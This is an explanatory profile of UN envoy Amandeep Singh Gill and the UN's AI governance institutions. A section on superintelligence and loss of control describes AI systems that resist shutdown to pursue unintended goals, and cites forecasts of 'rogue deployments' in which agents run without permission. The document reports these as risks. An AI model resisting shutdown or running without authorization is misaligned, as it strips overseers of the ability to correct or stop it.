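# Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's technology envoy, on global AI governance

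## Who is Amandeep Singh Gill, and which UN bodies does he speak for?

Amandeep Singh Gill, an Indian diplomat with an engineering degree, has been the UN Secretary-General's envoy on technology since 2022. Much of his work concerns the international governance of artificial intelligence, meaning the rules, standards and institutions through which countries might jointly manage a technology that a small number of companies build and much of the world uses. No UN body dealt with that subject as a whole when he arrived. In 2023, Secretary-General António Guterres convened an expert group, the High-level Advisory Body on AI. In 2024, member states adopted the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding agreement on digital cooperation. In 2025, the General Assembly, in which all 193 member states sit, founded the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance,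 a yearly meeting.

Gill promotes all of these in public, but strictly speaking he represents only the Secretary-General and his own office. He was a member of the Advisory Body, and his office supports the follow-up to the Compact. The Scientific Panel's members are independent of him, and national ambassadors chair the Global Dialogue.

### From disarmament to digital policy

Gill was born in Chandigarh, studied electronics and communications engineering there, and became a diplomat in 1992. He was posted to Tehran and Colombo, and came to specialize in arms control. He headed the Indian foreign ministry's disarmament division from 2013 to 2016, then spent two years as ambassador to the Conference on Disarmament, the Geneva forum where states negotiate arms-control treaties. The American Bazaar reported that he helped secure consensus recommendations on autonomous weapons in the same period.

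He also studied the multilateral diplomacy he was working in. His doctoral thesis at King's College London, "Nuclear Learning in Multilateral Forums", examines how diplomats come to understand nuclear issues. He later wrote a history of the four Nuclear Security Summits of 2010 to 2016 that treats them partly as a model of international learning. The same idea of learning underlies the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue, which exist to inform governments and cannot bind them.

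In 2018 he moved to digital policy as executive director of the secretariat for the Secretary-General's High-level Panel on Digital Cooperation. The panel's 2019 report outlined a possible UN technology envoy, whose role could include "light-touch coordination" of the many parties involved and spotting problems early, according to the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies' *About the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies*. So Gill ran the staff of the group that proposed the job he now holds. After his work for the panel, he headed a research collaborative on digital health and AI. Guterres appointed him envoy in June 2022, at the rank of Under-Secretary-General, and he took over from an acting envoy, according to the Geneva Graduate Institute's *UN Secretary-General Appoints Professor Amandeep Singh Gill as his Envoy on Technology* (2022).

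### What the envoy can and cannot do

On 1 January 2025 the envoy's office became the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies (ODET), and Gill's title changed to Under-Secretary-General and Special Envoy for Digital and Emerging Technologies. In its founding press release, the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies (2025) listed five tasks:

- act as advocate and focal point for digital cooperation;
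- facilitate policy dialogue that is "multistakeholder", meaning open to companies, researchers and civil society as well as governments;
- advise the UN's leadership on technology trends;
- coordinate the UN's own agencies;
- support the follow-up to the Global Digital Compact.

Gill's duties do not include regulation, and he cannot issue rules, inspect a company, demand information from a laboratory or commit a government to anything. His coordinating role inside the UN is also limited because other agencies keep their own mandates. UNESCO, for example, works on AI ethics, and the International Telecommunication Union works on technical standards. He can bring people together, put proposals to the Secretary-General and try to persuade others.

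Member states also kept the office small. Guterres had asked for ten new posts, but the General Assembly's budget advisers recommended against all ten, at least for the first phase. They also asked for a map of the UN's existing coordination bodies, to avoid duplication. The Assembly's budget committee followed that advice, according to *UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies established* by CADE, a civil society project on digital policy. The new office therefore started with posts converted from the old one.

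### The Advisory Body and its report

Guterres convened the Advisory Body on 26 October 2023 for twelve months. He chose its members from government nominations and a public call for candidates. The United Nations reports 39 members from 33 countries and over 2,000 nominations in *About the UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on AI*. Carme Artigas of Spain and James Manyika of Google were the co-chairs. Members served in a personal capacity, so company executives and government officials did not represent their employers.

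Gill is listed among the Advisory Body's 39 members, and his office housed its small secretariat, which was funded by donors outside the regular UN budget. Both roles matter when he cites the body's conclusions as independent expert advice. They do not make the text his own, though, since the members described it as a "majority consensus" and did not expect every member to endorse every point.

The interim report came out on 21 December 2023, less than two months after the launch. In a press release, *UN AI Advisory Body calls for grounding artificial intelligence in universal principles* (2023), the Advisory Body set out five principles for any new institution: include everyone, serve the public interest, govern data along with AI, build on existing institutions with the widest possible buy-in, and base its work on international law. It also named seven functions for international governance,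 ranging from mild ones, such as regular assessment of the state of AI, to considerably harder ones, including emergency response and binding norms of accountability.

The UN High-level Advisory Body on AI then held 18 expert sessions on single topics with more than 500 participants, received over 250 written submissions, and ran surveys on risks and opportunities. Its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, came out on 19 September 2024. The report described a "global governance deficit", citing participation in seven prominent international AI initiatives outside the UN. Seven countries had joined all of them and 118 had joined none, figures that UN officials have repeated ever since.

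The count fairly represents membership of the smaller groups, but it depends partly on which initiatives were sampled. One of the seven is a statement by G7 ministers, so at most seven countries could have joined them all. The sample also leaves out regional agreements, UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics and two General Assembly resolutions on AI from 2024. A government among the 118 may well have taken part in those.

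The report made seven recommendations. Member states acted on some of them in the September 2024 Compact, the December 2024 budget decision and the August 2025 General Assembly resolution.

| Recommendation | What it was for | What member states decided |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scientific panel | Report yearly on AI's capabilities, opportunities and risks, with quarterly digests and ad hoc warnings | Created it, with a narrower reporting duty |
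| 2. Policy dialogue | Bring governments and others together twice a year to share practices and, voluntarily, incidents | Created it, as a yearly meeting |
| 3. AI standards exchange | Keep a register of definitions and standards for evaluating AI, and find the gaps | Did not create one |
| 4. Capacity development network | Link training centres that offer expertise, computing power and data | Backed capacity-building partnerships, without founding the network |
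| 5. Global fund for AI | Pool money and gifts in kind for countries that lack the basics | Agreed only to consider a fund |
| 6. Global AI data framework | Set common definitions and standards for training data | Backed compatible national data rules instead |
| 7. AI office in the UN Secretariat | Support the other six and advise the Secretary-General | Created ODET, with a wider digital remit |

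States fully or almost fully accepted the proposals that produce meetings, reports and coordination. Proposals that would have needed new money or common technical rules stalled or came back in weaker form.

### Why the Advisory Body did not propose an AI agency

The Advisory Body was invited under its terms of reference to consider the functions, form and timeline of a new international agency for AI, but decided not to recommend one for the time being. This was partly because its members saw practical obstacles to building an institution on that scale, and preferred a network of light bodies that could start quickly.

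The Advisory Body also doubted the model that supporters of an AI agency often cite, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The IAEA helps countries use nuclear technology peacefully in exchange for guarantees that they will not build weapons with it. The Advisory Body argued that this bargain depended on features of nuclear technology that AI lacks. Nuclear work needs specific materials, which are unevenly distributed and largely under government control, and nuclear weapons are costly and hard to hide. AI has very wide uses, companies as well as states hold its most powerful forms, and turning it into a weapon may be neither expensive nor hard to hide. The comparison with the UN's civil aviation agency was weak for a different reason. An inspector can tell a civilian aircraft from a military one, but the same general-purpose AI model can be used for both civilian and military purposes.

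The members did leave the door open. If the risks became more serious and more concentrated, they wrote, states might need an institution with powers to monitor, verify and enforce. They suggested three possible triggers:

- the prospect of AI systems that nobody could control or contain;
- the deployment of systems that nobody could trace to a person, company or state;
- signs of "superintelligence", which they did not see in the systems of 2024.

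They also conceded that waiting for the threat to appear may leave the response too late, yet their list of triggers includes systems already in use. In the interim, they proposed a "watching brief", in which experts would monitor emerging threats, perhaps through the scientific panel. Member states would decide whether to open formal talks on an agency, and the list of triggers has no legal force.

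### The Global Digital Compact

World leaders adopted the Global Digital Compact on 22 September 2024 as an annex to the Pact for the Future, a broader declaration from the same summit. The Advisory Body had released its report three days earlier. That left too little time to rewrite a negotiated text, so any influence the Advisory Body had on the Compact must have come mostly through its interim report and its briefings to member states that spring.

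The Compact has five objectives, and only the last is about AI:

1. Close digital divides, for instance by connecting all schools and hospitals to the internet.
2. Widen access to the digital economy and its benefits.
3. Foster an open, safe and secure digital space that respects human rights, including protection for children online.
4. Develop fair and compatible approaches to governing data.
5. Improve the international governance of AI for the benefit of humanity.

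Under the fifth objective, states committed to establishing the Scientific Panel and starting the Global Dialogue. According to *United Nations Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies*, Digital Watch's profile of Gill's office, they also promised partnerships for AI capacity building, which gives countries the skills, data, computing power and institutions to use and govern AI, and agreed to consider a global fund. In a separate passage, they asked the Secretary-General to propose a permanent office for digital cooperation, which became ODET.

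The Compact is not legally binding. A government that ignores it faces no penalty, and companies are not parties to it. The two AI bodies were its firmest part because the General Assembly could create them by itself. But the Compact left open how large the panel would be, who would choose its members and what the Dialogue could produce, and settling those points took almost another year.

### The Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue

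Costa Rica and Spain led the negotiations, with support from ODET. On 26 August 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted the result, resolution 79/325, without a vote. The resolution, whose title begins *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), is the founding document of both bodies.

The Scientific Panel has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. The Secretary-General issues an open call with published criteria, weighs the candidates' expertise along with geographical and gender balance, and recommends a list of 40. The General Assembly then appoints them. No more than two members may share a nationality or an employer. Candidates must disclose financial, professional and personal conflicts of interest, and keep doing so after appointment. UN employees cannot serve, so Gill, who had a seat on the Advisory Body, could not sit on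 the Panel.

The panel's main duty is to write one summary report a year, which must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". This means its members may describe a risk and the evidence on what reduces it, but may not tell governments which policy to adopt. They synthesise existing research, and the resolution gives them no power to test AI systems or get information from the companies that build them. They can add thematic briefs where they see a need. The Advisory Body had asked for more, with quarterly digests and special reports when new risks emerged.

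The Global Dialogue is where the panel presents its report. It meets once a year for up to two days, alternately in Geneva and New York, alongside larger UN events. The resolution lists seven subjects:

- safe, secure and trustworthy AI;
- gaps in countries' capacity;
- the social, economic, ethical, cultural, linguistic and technical effects of AI;
- compatibility between national approaches to governance;
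- human rights;
- transparency, accountability and human oversight;
- open-source software, open data and open models.

Two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country, pick the Dialogue's main topics and write a summary afterwards. The co-chairs of the first Dialogue, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, were the UN ambassadors of Estonia and El Salvador, according to the UN's official event page, *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*.

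Unlike a treaty, a co-chairs' summary does not bind states, and they do not negotiate its wording. For the second Dialogue, in New York in 2027, the co-chairs are to hold talks among governments to agree on "common understandings" about the priorities for international AI governance. These would also be non-binding, but they are the closest the arrangement comes to a negotiated outcome.

The opening paragraph of the General Assembly's resolution also limits both bodies to the non-military domain, which excludes military AI, the subject closest to Gill's earlier career. The Assembly provided no new budget. It told the Secretary-General to support the two bodies "within existing resources" and invited governments, companies and foundations to make voluntary contributions, on condition that these are public.

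The General Assembly may decide whether to continue both bodies' terms of reference when it reviews the Compact in 2027. Schoemaker (2026), in *UN's Global Digital Compact Review Could Sideline the Global South*, argued that a procedural choice about the scope of that review could largely settle the UN's role in governing technology, possibly before the next Secretary-General takes office on 1 January 2027. Guterres, who appointed Gill and convened the Advisory Body, is leaving after a decade in the post (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026, *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI*). The Secretary-General appoints the envoy, so Guterres's successor will decide who holds that post during the review.

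## Why does he want AI governed through the UN, and by what means?

Gill cannot compel anyone, so he has to persuade. His argument begins with who gets to decide. In October 2022, four months after his appointment, he addressed a summit of the Geneva Science and Diplomacy Anticipator (GESDA), a foundation that tracks emerging science for policymakers. Gill (2022), in *Remarks by the Envoy on Technology at the 2nd Annual GESDA Summit*, urged scientists to ask "Who is making the choices and for whom?" He also complained that technologists ignore the past, and quoted a computer scientist who had said in 2018 that only the future matters.

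He wants AI governed through the UN, where every country has a seat, because he worries about unequal power. Because of his reading of history, especially nuclear history, he also wants governments to start working together on AI before a crisis.

### The case for a universal forum

Gill explained his reasons at length in a February 2023 Carnegie Council podcast, *Technology Governance and the Role of Multilateralism, with Amandeep Singh Gill*. The hosts were Wendell Wallach, who had long campaigned for international governance of AI, and Anja Kaspersen, a former director of disarmament affairs at the UN in Geneva.

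Gill said that no other forum includes every country, and that the UN already has specialist bodies for fields from health to meteorology. It also has agreed standards for judging a technology, among which he named human rights law and the Sustainable Development Goals, 17 goals for 2030 on matters such as poverty, hunger and climate change. On this view, governments can object to an abusive surveillance system, for example, without waiting for new AI law, because human rights treaties already apply. He added that the Global Digital Compact, which states had yet to negotiate, would take the subject to national leaders and so carry more weight with companies. Good rules in one region would achieve little, he said, if they did not reach "the next billion to come online" in Africa, southern Asia and Latin America.

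UN talks are slow because all states are formally equal, some know far more about AI than others, and they usually look for consensus. Gill accepts this slowness as "a tradeoff that we must embrace", since faster talks among a few like-minded countries leave the rest out. He thought thorough preparation, wider consultation and flexible use of the UN's procedural rules could speed up the talks.

Wallach also wanted AI governance at the UN, but he doubted the UN could deliver it. He said that consensus was slow, that the companies involved were often more powerful than all but a few states, and that few states understood the technology at all. If the UN could not act, people would have to build something outside it.

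Gill conceded much of this. He said the UN still reflected the world of 1945 and needed more in-house technical expertise. He also said governments negotiate badly on technology because foreign ministries send the diplomats, who may lack the resources or inclination to consult the ministries that know the subject. He proposed bringing companies, researchers and civil society into the discussion. That is a reasonable answer to the negotiators' lack of expertise, and the Scientific Panel, which came later, gives every government the same evidence.

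Governing AI through the UN is a much weaker answer to corporate power. A company that joins a consultation gains influence without taking on any obligation, and Gill named nothing the UN could do if the company then ignored the result. He observed that more governments had recognized the power of technology firms and now coordinated better with their domestic ones, but a country with no large AI company has no such firm to coordinate with.

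Universal membership does not prove that the UN can act in time, or rule out a smaller group starting first and letting others join later. Gill himself said that the outcome should not be "exclusive to the United Nations". His case is most convincing for work that needs everyone, such as sharing evidence or helping countries that are behind. It is least convincing for restraining the few firms and states that build the most powerful systems, because their agreement matters more than universal agreement.

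### A lesson from the nuclear arms race

In a July 2024 interview for TIME's *Amandeep Singh Gill*, he said that governments had missed two or three chances to restrain nuclear competition in the 1940s and 1950s, including the London talks of the mid-1950s. They took steps, "almost as emergency measures", only after the arms race had taken off and the Cuban Missile Crisis had brought the world close to nuclear war. He wants governments to form "habits of working together" on AI before a crisis forces them to act.

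Gill did not say what was on offer in London, who turned it down or why a deal would have lasted, so the example is weak evidence. Both the United States and the Soviet Union had tested nuclear weapons by 1949, so an agreement in the mid-1950s might have limited their arms race but would have come too late to prevent it.

The general point about timing is more plausible. The Advisory Body's objections to copying the nuclear agency don't apply to it, because they concerned inspections and materials, and Gill takes from nuclear history only the advice to begin early.

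He thought 2024 offered such an opening. He cited two General Assembly resolutions on AI, one from the United States and one from China, that both countries had supported and the Assembly had adopted by consensus. But Lynch (2024), in *Who will control the internet?*, reported that Washington backed the Chinese text only after Beijing made concessions, including changes to a passage that called for a central UN role in AI governance. The two governments therefore cooperated partly by weakening the idea that Gill was promoting.

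### The autonomous weapons principles

Gill's main example of successful UN work on AI is one he took part in. Lethal autonomous weapons select targets and apply force without human intervention. Governments began discussing them in 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms. Gill chaired the expert group on the subject, and in 2018 the Convention's 125 parties agreed on ten guiding principles. They added an eleventh a year later. As he and Kaspersen described them on the podcast, the principles cover these points:

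- international humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, applies fully to all weapons, including autonomous ones;
- states must consider a weapon's whole life cycle, from development onwards;
- there must be a responsible chain of human command and control;
- developers should assess and reduce risks, and protect systems against hacking and false data;
- states should consider the danger that terrorists acquire such weapons, and the danger of an arms race;
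- nobody should attribute human qualities to the machines.

Gill preferred this to negotiating a treaty immediately because a treaty would take years while the technology moved on, and the need for consensus might make it meaningless. His rule was "you get what you can and then you build on top of that". He said a later exercise at the IEEE, an engineers' association, had found that militaries were referring to the principles as they developed these technologies.

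Gill acknowledged, however, that a reference in a military document does not show that anyone built a weapon differently. "We do not have a mechanism today to actually check", he told Wallach, apart from the weapons reviews that some countries carry out. He warned that people would tire of principles that nobody put into practice.

Verification would be hard even with a mandate. Wallach pointed out that the difference between a human-controlled weapon and an autonomous one may be some software or a switch that outsiders cannot easily find. Kaspersen concluded that states can only agree on what they know they can verify. Gill accepted that traditional arms control might not work here, and proposed confidential exchanges in which military professionals tell each other about failures. He gave a nuclear precedent in which one side deliberately leaked the design of permissive action links, devices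 that kept its nuclear weapons safe, because everyone gained if the other side had them too.

In November 2026 the Convention's parties had a chance to move from principles to law. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) had argued that the expert group's draft already offered a "strong and sufficient basis" for negotiating a binding agreement. Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, proposed starting negotiations. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that a clear majority supported a binding protocol by 2028. But the parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement.

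At about 2:00 on the final night, according to Løvold, the draft still committed states to "negotiate" an instrument that included "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By 3:30 the draft committed states only to "elaborate" an instrument, and the prohibitions had been removed. Løvold writes for Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty, but the Associated Press also reported in ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) that states agreed to two more years of discussion without committing to binding rules. Guterres had set 2026 as the deadline for launching negotiations.

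An ICRC official told reporters in August that armies were already using autonomous weapons on the battlefield (Al-Monitor, 2026), although experts knew of no confirmed case in which a fully autonomous weapon had directly targeted people.

Eight years after the principles, Gill looks right that a treaty would have been hard to get, since the same states could have blocked one in 2018. But the second half of his rule, building on what you get, has not worked so far. He tends to treat a lack of shared understanding as the obstacle. In Geneva, most governments understood the issue well enough to want negotiations, but they lacked the consent of Russia and the United States. Løvold concluded that states that want binding rules must now pursue them outside the Convention, much as Wallach had suggested for AI governance in general.

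### How he would keep up with the technology

Gill calls the gap between fast technology and slow institutions the "pacing problem". He told TIME that treaties and confidence-building measures, the usual tools of arms control, are inadequate for AI. He would combine "hard" norms, which are legally binding, with "soft" ones such as principles and voluntary commitments, because "negotiating hard norms is tough these days".

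He does not think soft norms are enough, because purely voluntary commitments widen what he called the accountability gap. But the Compact and the two UN bodies that followed it are all soft measures. For now, the binding rules in the mixture he wants have to come from existing international law and from national or regional legislation.

He expects regular meetings to make up for some of this. On the podcast he compared the Global Digital Compact to the UN's compacts on migration and refugees, where governments discuss the agreed norms again at large forums every two or four years. These meetings give countries a place to report what failed and put some public pressure on them to have something to report, though each government still describes its own conduct.

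Gill also wants almost constant "software reboots", meaning that governments should keep updating their understanding of what AI is and does. One of his examples was a medical algorithm that continues to learn after a regulator has approved it. Its performance eventually changes so much that the approval is meaningless, and somebody has to decide when to test it again. The Scientific Panel is the UN's main answer to this need, but it reports only once a year.

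The last part of his method is to bring developers, regulators and diplomats into the same room until they share a sense that something is wrong, because developers know more than regulators, and regulators know more than diplomats. Company executives may not admit the problem in public, because they do not want governments to start writing rules, but they may "go and just do what needs to be done".

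This could well happen when a fix is cheap, or when the harm would also hurt the company. It seems much less likely when the fix would cost revenue or let a competitor get ahead. And if companies act quietly, as Gill expects, outsiders can't tell whether the meeting changed anything.

### No general treaty, but a ban on some weapons

Gill argued in 2026 that the world was not yet ready for an AI version of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, according to NDTV's *AI Reshaping Jobs. It Needs Rules, Not Panic*. Under that treaty, five recognised nuclear powers keep their weapons, the other members promise not to acquire any, and international inspectors check that they keep that promise. NDTV paraphrased the remark and gave no reason for it. His earlier statements suggest a few reasons: binding rules are hard to negotiate, nobody has a reliable way to verify limits on AI, and the technology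 has uses in every sector. A treaty that allowed some countries to have advanced AI and forbade others would also fit badly with his demand for inclusion.

In the same interview he made an exception for "niche applications like lethal autonomous weapons". He cited Guterres's call to ban systems that take life-and-death decisions without human involvement, though his own wording, that such weapons "should be avoided", was slightly softer.

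These positions are compatible. A ban on one military use would not require limits on general-purpose models, and it would extend a body of law that armed forces already claim to follow. But the Geneva talks showed that even this narrower aim is not easy to achieve, and a ban would also face the verification problem. Gill can do little to advance a ban himself. He told Wallach that military issues were no longer part of his remit, and the General Assembly excluded them from the work of the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue.

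### One global approach and many national rules

In *5 Questions for…Amandeep Singh Gill*, a 2025 interview with the German development ministry's platform BMZ Digital.Global, Gill called for a global approach to AI governance "rather than fragmented, nation-specific strategies". A few sentences later, he wanted "space for diverse regulatory approaches" that respect social and cultural differences. Taken literally, these statements conflict, since diverse national rules are more or less what critics of fragmentation complain about.

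Global governance is compatible with different national laws if "global" means that governments share basic norms, definitions and ways of testing AI. Gill's remarks to NDTV support this reading. He said the UN's approach was not "top-down", and that countries would learn from each other while basing their rules on human rights, sustainable development and the UN Charter. With shared testing methods, a company might be able to use one safety evaluation in several countries, even if those countries punished violations differently.

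Gill leaves open who decides when a national rule departs too far from the common base. A government could defend AI censorship as a cultural choice while others called it a breach of human rights. Gill's own standards would weigh against the censorship, but his proposals give no one the authority to rule on the case. In the BMZ interview, he also mentioned the debate over whether AI rules need to be binding, but did not take a side.

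### The dispute over the Compact and WSIS

Before the Compact, the UN had held the World Summit on the Information Society (WSIS) in two sessions, in 2003 and 2005. The summit produced a set of development goals known as action lines, and the Internet Governance Forum, where governments, companies, engineers and civil society discuss the internet. Some participants in that system thought Gill's project gave governments too much control, and others thought it duplicated the work of WSIS bodies.

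The first complaint came from the technical community. In June 2023 Gill described digital cooperation as "tripartite", with governments, the private sector and civil society as its three groups, CircleID (2023) reported. Costerton, Wilson and Curran (2023), who all led organisations that coordinate internet names and addresses, objected in *The Global Digital Compact* that this overlooked the technical community's distinct role. The Internet Governance Project, a long-time supporter of the same organisations, said it was puzzled by the complaint. Four months before the disputed remark, Gill had listed the "tech community" separately from civil society on the Carnegie podcast.

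A more serious protest followed in July 2024, while states were negotiating the Compact. More than 30 internet pioneers, including Vint Cerf and Tim Berners-Lee, addressed *An Open Letter to the United Nations* (2024) to Guterres and Gill. They feared that the Compact would be "largely a creation of governments". They had some reason for this fear, because China and the Group of 77, a bloc of more than 130 developing countries, had proposed amendments that would give governments a "leading role" in internet governance.

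One signatory, Konstantinos Komaitis of the Atlantic Council, told Lynch that Gill wanted to "seize control of the process". David Kaye, a former UN expert on freedom of expression, did not think Gill wanted to damage the technical cooperation that keeps the internet working across borders. But he said that moving decisions to the UN naturally moves them into a "state-dominated environment". Kaye's criticism is harder for Gill to answer because it does not depend on Gill's intentions.

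Gill addressed both worries at a WSIS session in July 2025, which Digital Watch's *Bridging Visions* (2025) transcribed. He said that the Compact opened by endorsing WSIS principles, relied on existing forums and avoided new reporting channels, and that the committee overseeing its implementation was temporary. He called new processes on AI and data governance "necessary additionalities" because these subjects cut across security, human rights and development, where "you need stronger engagement of governments". He thus rejected the charge of duplication but partly accepted the other, since he wants governments to do more on AI than they have done on the internet, though he believes they can do so without pushing other groups out.

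His office took a firmer line later in 2025, when diplomats drafted the outcome of the twenty-year WSIS review. The draft called for UN agencies to write a joint road map for bringing the Compact's commitments into the WSIS system, an idea that had come out of two years of consultations. In written comments, the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies called the request redundant because agencies had already mapped how the two agendas overlapped. It wanted other paragraphs deleted because they would place an agreement between world leaders under a technical one between ministers, which it called a "peculiar inversion". The office also supported a longer mandate and a stronger secretariat for the Internet Governance Forum, which is evidence against the suspicion that Gill wanted to sideline the forum. It defended a separate track for the Compact, which it has a stake in keeping.

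## Which dangers does he put first, and how would he spread AI's benefits?

In a lecture in New Delhi on 16 February 2026, the opening day of an international AI summit there, Gill described the dangers he wants these institutions to deal with. He called AI an "idiot savant", according to ThePrint's *AI both 'idiot' and 'savant', can replace human experts with virtual workers* (2026). By "idiot" he meant that AI is brittle. For example, a model trained on sharp wildlife photographs mistakes blurred backgrounds for animals. He called it a "savant" because systems such as ChatGPT and Gemini can now solve multi-step problems and manage whole software projects.

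He divided the policy problem into opportunities, risks and readiness. The opportunities include faster scientific discovery and gains in health, farming and climate action. Readiness means how prepared people and institutions are, and he extended his idea of a pacing problem to individuals because they also struggle to keep up.

### The risks, by the weight he gives them

Gill doesn't rank the risks, but he talks about jobs first and in the most detail. He told NDTV that AI was already reducing human involvement in coding at software companies by 20 to 40%, and that it was automating call-centre work. He thought India was especially exposed, and that workers at the lower end of its outsourcing industry faced the greatest risk. Companies may use the time saved on coding to write more software rather than cut jobs. But in ANI's *UN Envoy* (2026), an interview from the same week as the lecture,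 he said employment in some sectors would definitely fall even as new jobs appeared. He wants retraining, a safety net and a new social contract between employers and workers.

Concentrated wealth and power come next. He warned NDTV of "a few countries, few companies controlling the value coming out of AI".

Gill spent less time on misinformation in these talks, although in November 2025 he had told a conference in Hyderabad that it was one of the biggest risks. He also warned, in the transcript from the Digital Empowerment Foundation (2025), that governments sometimes respond with excessive measures such as internet shutdowns, which damage free expression and development.

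It is harder to tell where Gill ranks the loss of human connection and agency. He told NDTV that it worried him more than "robots taking over humanity", but he has proposed little policy on it. He fears that people will lose touch with each other and with themselves, and be distracted from problems such as climate change. In New Delhi he added that dependence on AI might weaken people's thinking. He has mostly responded with advice. In September 2026, he told students at Lehigh University to leave "what can be counted and documented" to the machine and spend the time saved on everything else.

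### Superintelligence and loss of control

When NDTV asked about machines taking over, Gill said "I hope not" and that humans "should always be masters of technology". In New Delhi, though, he listed superintelligence among the unknowns and mentioned AI models whose behaviour nobody can explain. He can consistently call superintelligence an unknown and still worry more about jobs. But saying that humans should stay in charge is not a reason to expect that they will.

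People who put loss of control first usually start with AI being used to build better AI. If AI systems did most of the research, progress could be so fast that humans could no longer check the work. Developers have no reliable way to make sure that such systems have the goals they intended. A system with other goals would have a reason to resist being shut down, because it could not pursue them once it was off. None of this requires robots or consciousness. Later governments can tax a monopoly or retrain workers, but nobody may be able to reverse a lasting loss of control, so the precautions have to come first.

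Recent evidence has made the argument harder to dismiss as science fiction. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimated in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that the company was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with anything from 1.3 to 3 times plausible. It guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. In response, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) moved its forecasts for a "superhuman AI researcher" to 2027. They expect that by then a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks self-improvement at that speed would probably kill everyone, though he accepts that the estimates could be wrong or progress could hit a bottleneck.

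In a June progress report, METR (2026) also expected that harder-to-stop "rogue deployments", in which AI agents run without permission, would become substantially more plausible within months.

These forecasts rely heavily on one company, which redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and they could easily be off by years. Even so, Gill's low ranking of this danger fits poorly with his view of history. He faults governments for waiting until the Cuban Missile Crisis to restrain nuclear weapons, and at Lehigh he wanted action on AI before it repeated the harms of social media, where regulation often came too late. The UN's Scientific Panel warned in July that safeguards were not keeping pace with AI's capabilities, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for safe, inclusive AI benefiting all* (2026).

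His best defence is probably that job losses and unequal access affect nearly every UN member now, and that most governments can do something about them. By contrast, a handful of companies and two or three governments will decide how fast AI research is automated. This justifies what his office works on, but it doesn't show that automating AI research is less dangerous.

### Did AI go from ten minutes to hours?

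"A year ago, AI worked on real tasks for just 10 minutes alone", Gill said in New Delhi. "Now it's hours, soon, days or weeks". ThePrint gives no source for the figures, but they resemble METR's "time horizons".

METR has skilled people complete a set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. It then runs an AI model on the same tasks and fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the human time. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the predicted chance of success is 50%.

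Gill's starting figure is too low on that measure. METR's March 2025 paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, put the best models at about 50 minutes. (METR also publishes shorter horizons for 80% success, and Gill may have had one of those in mind.) He was right about "hours". In mid-January 2026, a month before the lecture, the longest published horizon was about five hours. Days after the lecture, METR put a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*).

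The error about the starting point matters less than it might seem. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks that take people 2 minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks that take 30. Most of the real progress is on tasks longer than half an hour, which is where the models advanced during Gill's year.

The prediction of "days" has also come true. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) measured time horizons of up to 27 hours in November, more than three human working days, and found that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, they would reach a 40-hour working week in about two months. The growth rate is more certain than the individual figures. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) varied the assumptions about human completion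 times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10%, but that a systematic error in those times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way.

Gill is wrong to use the word "alone". METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* states that a horizon measures how hard a task is, not how long an AI can act by itself. The AI usually finishes the task several times faster than a person would.

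That weakens his next step, from time horizons to "virtual workers" who replace human experts. One of the original paper's main authors cautioned in a January note for METR (2026) that some work is worth automating only at a success rate of 98% or more, and that horizons for visual computer tasks were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the forecasts with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At 80% success, Naam's ratios imply horizons on real work of only about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google, close to the figure that Gill had placed in the past. Naam has almost no data from Anthropic, however, so his comparison can't rule out that the company is well ahead.

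### Statistical tricks and understanding

Gill also told the New Delhi audience that AI models perform "just statistical tricks, not real understanding". At Lehigh he similarly contrasted models, which recognize patterns and calculate probabilities, with people, who draw on experience, context and social learning.

Later results have undermined this as a claim about what models can do. In October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus, as OpenAI reported in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026). In November, Anthropic and OpenAI each released an AI-written proof of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture about the limits of efficient calculation, open since the late 1970s. Scott Aaronson described those proofs in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). All of these proofs have versions in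 Lean, a program that checks every logical step. The models could not have copied them from their training data, because nobody had proved these results before.

Whether the models understand the proofs depends on what "understand" means. If it means using ideas correctly in cases they haven't been shown, they understand some mathematics. If it means consciously grasping the subject, a correct proof doesn't settle the question. The fact that the models work by statistics doesn't settle it either, just as the fact that brains work by electrical signals doesn't show that people understand nothing.

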